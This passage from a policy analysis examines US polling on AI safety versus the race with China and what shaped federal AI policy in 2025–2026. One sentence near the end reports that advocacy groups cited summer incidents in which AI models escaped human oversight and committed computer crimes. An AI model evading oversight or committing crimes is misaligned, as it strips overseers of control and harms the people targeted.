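| Echelon Insights, reported by Poynter | May 2025, 1,022 voters | Views on state and federal AI regulation and on the ten-year ban | 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate; 59% opposed the ban |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | Limited regulation 43%; strict rules 33%; not sure 23% |
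| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI | Extremely or very 43%; somewhat 34%; not too or not at all 22% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%; innovation 12%; not sure 11% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | September 2026, 2,140 adults | How important various goals should be for the government's approach to AI | Extremely or very important: human control, about 80%; innovation, about half; competing with China, slightly fewer |

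In one poll, safety led innovation by 64 points. In another, where the question mentioned China, respondents chose light regulation over strict rules as the bigger risk by only 10 points. This difference doesn't show that mentioning China removes most of the support for safety rules, because the polls also differed in date, sample and wording. People who answered in September had lived through a summer of alarming AI incidents, and the phrase "strict government regulations" may put off people who respond well to the word "safety".

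Even in the Napolitan poll, more voters worried about light regulation than about losing to China. This was true of both Republicans (48%) and Democrats (42%), though the gap between the parties is small enough to be chance. In Pew's survey, Republicans cared much more than Democrats about leading the world in AI (54% to 34%). The two polls suggest that many Republican voters, like the Republican governors, want America to lead in AI but don't want AI companies left unregulated.

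Americans also didn't need persuading that China was a serious competitor. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Warnings about falling behind could work well on people who already believe it is happening, but fewer than half of respondents said that leading was very important. Older people cared most, with 56% of those aged 65 or over calling leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

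*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC survey, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was moving too quickly, while 8% thought it was moving too slowly. A legislator cannot tell from these figures how many adults would support a slowdown if China did not join it. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), voters were almost evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%).

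### Whether race framing changes minds

No published experiment appears to have tested whether framing AI development as a race reduces support for AI safety rules. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking two randomly chosen groups about the same rule and warning only one of them that the rule might help China. A third group could read the same warning along with the name of the company that paid for it.

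The closest research is *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). It gave them arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass tests before companies could use them for decisions about loans, jobs or medical care. Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, including one that caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% favoured the tests at the end, with slightly more support from Republicans than from Democrats. People can evidently find an argument convincing without changing their view of the policy. But none of the opposing arguments mentioned China or an AI race. The tests were also for programs that make everyday decisions, and the participants came from panels of volunteers.

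Another study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people compared imaginary policies whose features varied at random. People in every country preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation, and on average they preferred international rules to national ones. The results don't show how people would react to a warning that a particular rival was about to win the AI race.

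### What moved policy

Hidden campaigns are a poor explanation for the ten-year ban, because Leading the Future and Build American AI did not exist when the House passed it. Facebook's American Edge Project may have made the China argument more familiar, but Cruz and Obernolte could have heard it from many people who made it openly. Build American AI started paying creators in the spring of 2026, and the proposals for preemption became narrower over the following months. The campaign may have slowed that narrowing, but there is no sign that it did.

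Open lobbying explains more than undisclosed advocacy does. Support from companies such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz helps explain why preemption kept returning after it failed. But lobbying alone couldn't win enough votes, and Anthropic funded the other side.

Access to the White House probably had more influence on the form of federal policy. In September 2026 the administration announced an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An agreement that companies help to write usually suits them better than a law. Soon after the accord was announced, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", a week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI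 "Super Intelligence Force"*).

Ortutay and Sanders report that by then even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted because he thought China would gain an advantage, so he was not simply repeating what those companies told him. Investors and chipmakers with other interests may have encouraged him, but he had long used the race argument and may well believe it.

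Sincere concern about security best explains the administration's change of direction in 2026. Bullock writes that officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. Their statements and actions changed markedly after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The Super Intelligence Force had also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation are unlikely to have paid for lobbying that led to this result. Anthropic had long asked for more testing and was happier with the result than most, but others could judge the danger from the model's abilities without relying on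 its lobbyists.

The same concern spread in Congress. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators for binding standards and for protection of state laws. They cited the summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and even committed computer crimes. Some of these groups depend on the donors whom David Sacks attacked, so their letter is also a product of organised money, although the incidents were not. The same week, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

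Public anger over jobs and data centres made it risky for politicians to be seen helping the industry, and probably made preemption harder to pass. Sledge links the AI super PACs' retreat from close races to that anger. The anger explains the content of the safety bills less well, because voters who object to a noisy data centre nearby aren't asking for government evaluators inside OpenAI. AI was also rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

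Industry influence may have been most effective at preventing votes. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September 2026, including one that would have required incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That influence may not be the reason, since most bills in any Congress stall this way and an election was approaching. House leaders don't have to explain why they leave a bill off the schedule, so the public record probably wouldn't show whether a donor or lobbyist had persuaded them to wait.
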